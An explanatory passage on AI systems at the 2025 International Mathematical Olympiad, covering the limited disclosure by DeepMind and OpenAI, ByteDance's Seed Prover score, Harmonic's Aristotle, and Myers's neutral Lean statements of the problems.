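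Outsiders knew less about these systems than they eventually learned about AlphaProof. *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, a critical article from that summer, complained that neither company had given substantial information about how it had designed and trained its system. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing, any human involvement and whether the results could be reproduced. He did say that correct proofs are valid, whoever or whatever produces them.

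Other companies entered the 2025 contest with systems that used Lean. ByteDance Seed (2025), the AI research team of the Chinese company that created TikTok, reported that its system Seed Prover took part by official invitation and received 30 points after three days. ByteDance says the IMO certified this score. Seed Prover received seven points for each of four problems and two for the first problem, so somebody must have judged how much an incomplete solution was worth. It completed proofs of the first five problems after a longer search, but the 30 points counted only its work within the time limit.

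Harmonic, a start-up with a system called Aristotle, also posted Lean proofs for five of the six problems. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* noted that the questions needed rewriting to suit the language of these models. The two entries resembled AlphaProof's in this respect. The organisers had issued no Lean version, so each company had to write its own statements, have a model write them, or use someone else's. Any comparison with AlphaProof depends on which of these the company did.

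On 16 July 2025, Myers published his own Lean statements of that year's problems, a neutral version that entrants could use. He wrote that entrants who reported results in Lean without a shared version had "earned criticism" for making their results hard to compare. Any version would do if the entrants agreed on it and it followed conventions that the Lean community had accepted beforehand. Rute doubted that Numina, the only team he knew of that had announced an attempt, would use Myers's statements.

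Myers exempted systems that read the original problem and use Lean only internally, because nobody has to give them a formal statement. But he thought their developers should also test the Lean component on an independent, neutral statement of each problem. He wrote that referees should ask for this test if a submitted paper didn't include it.
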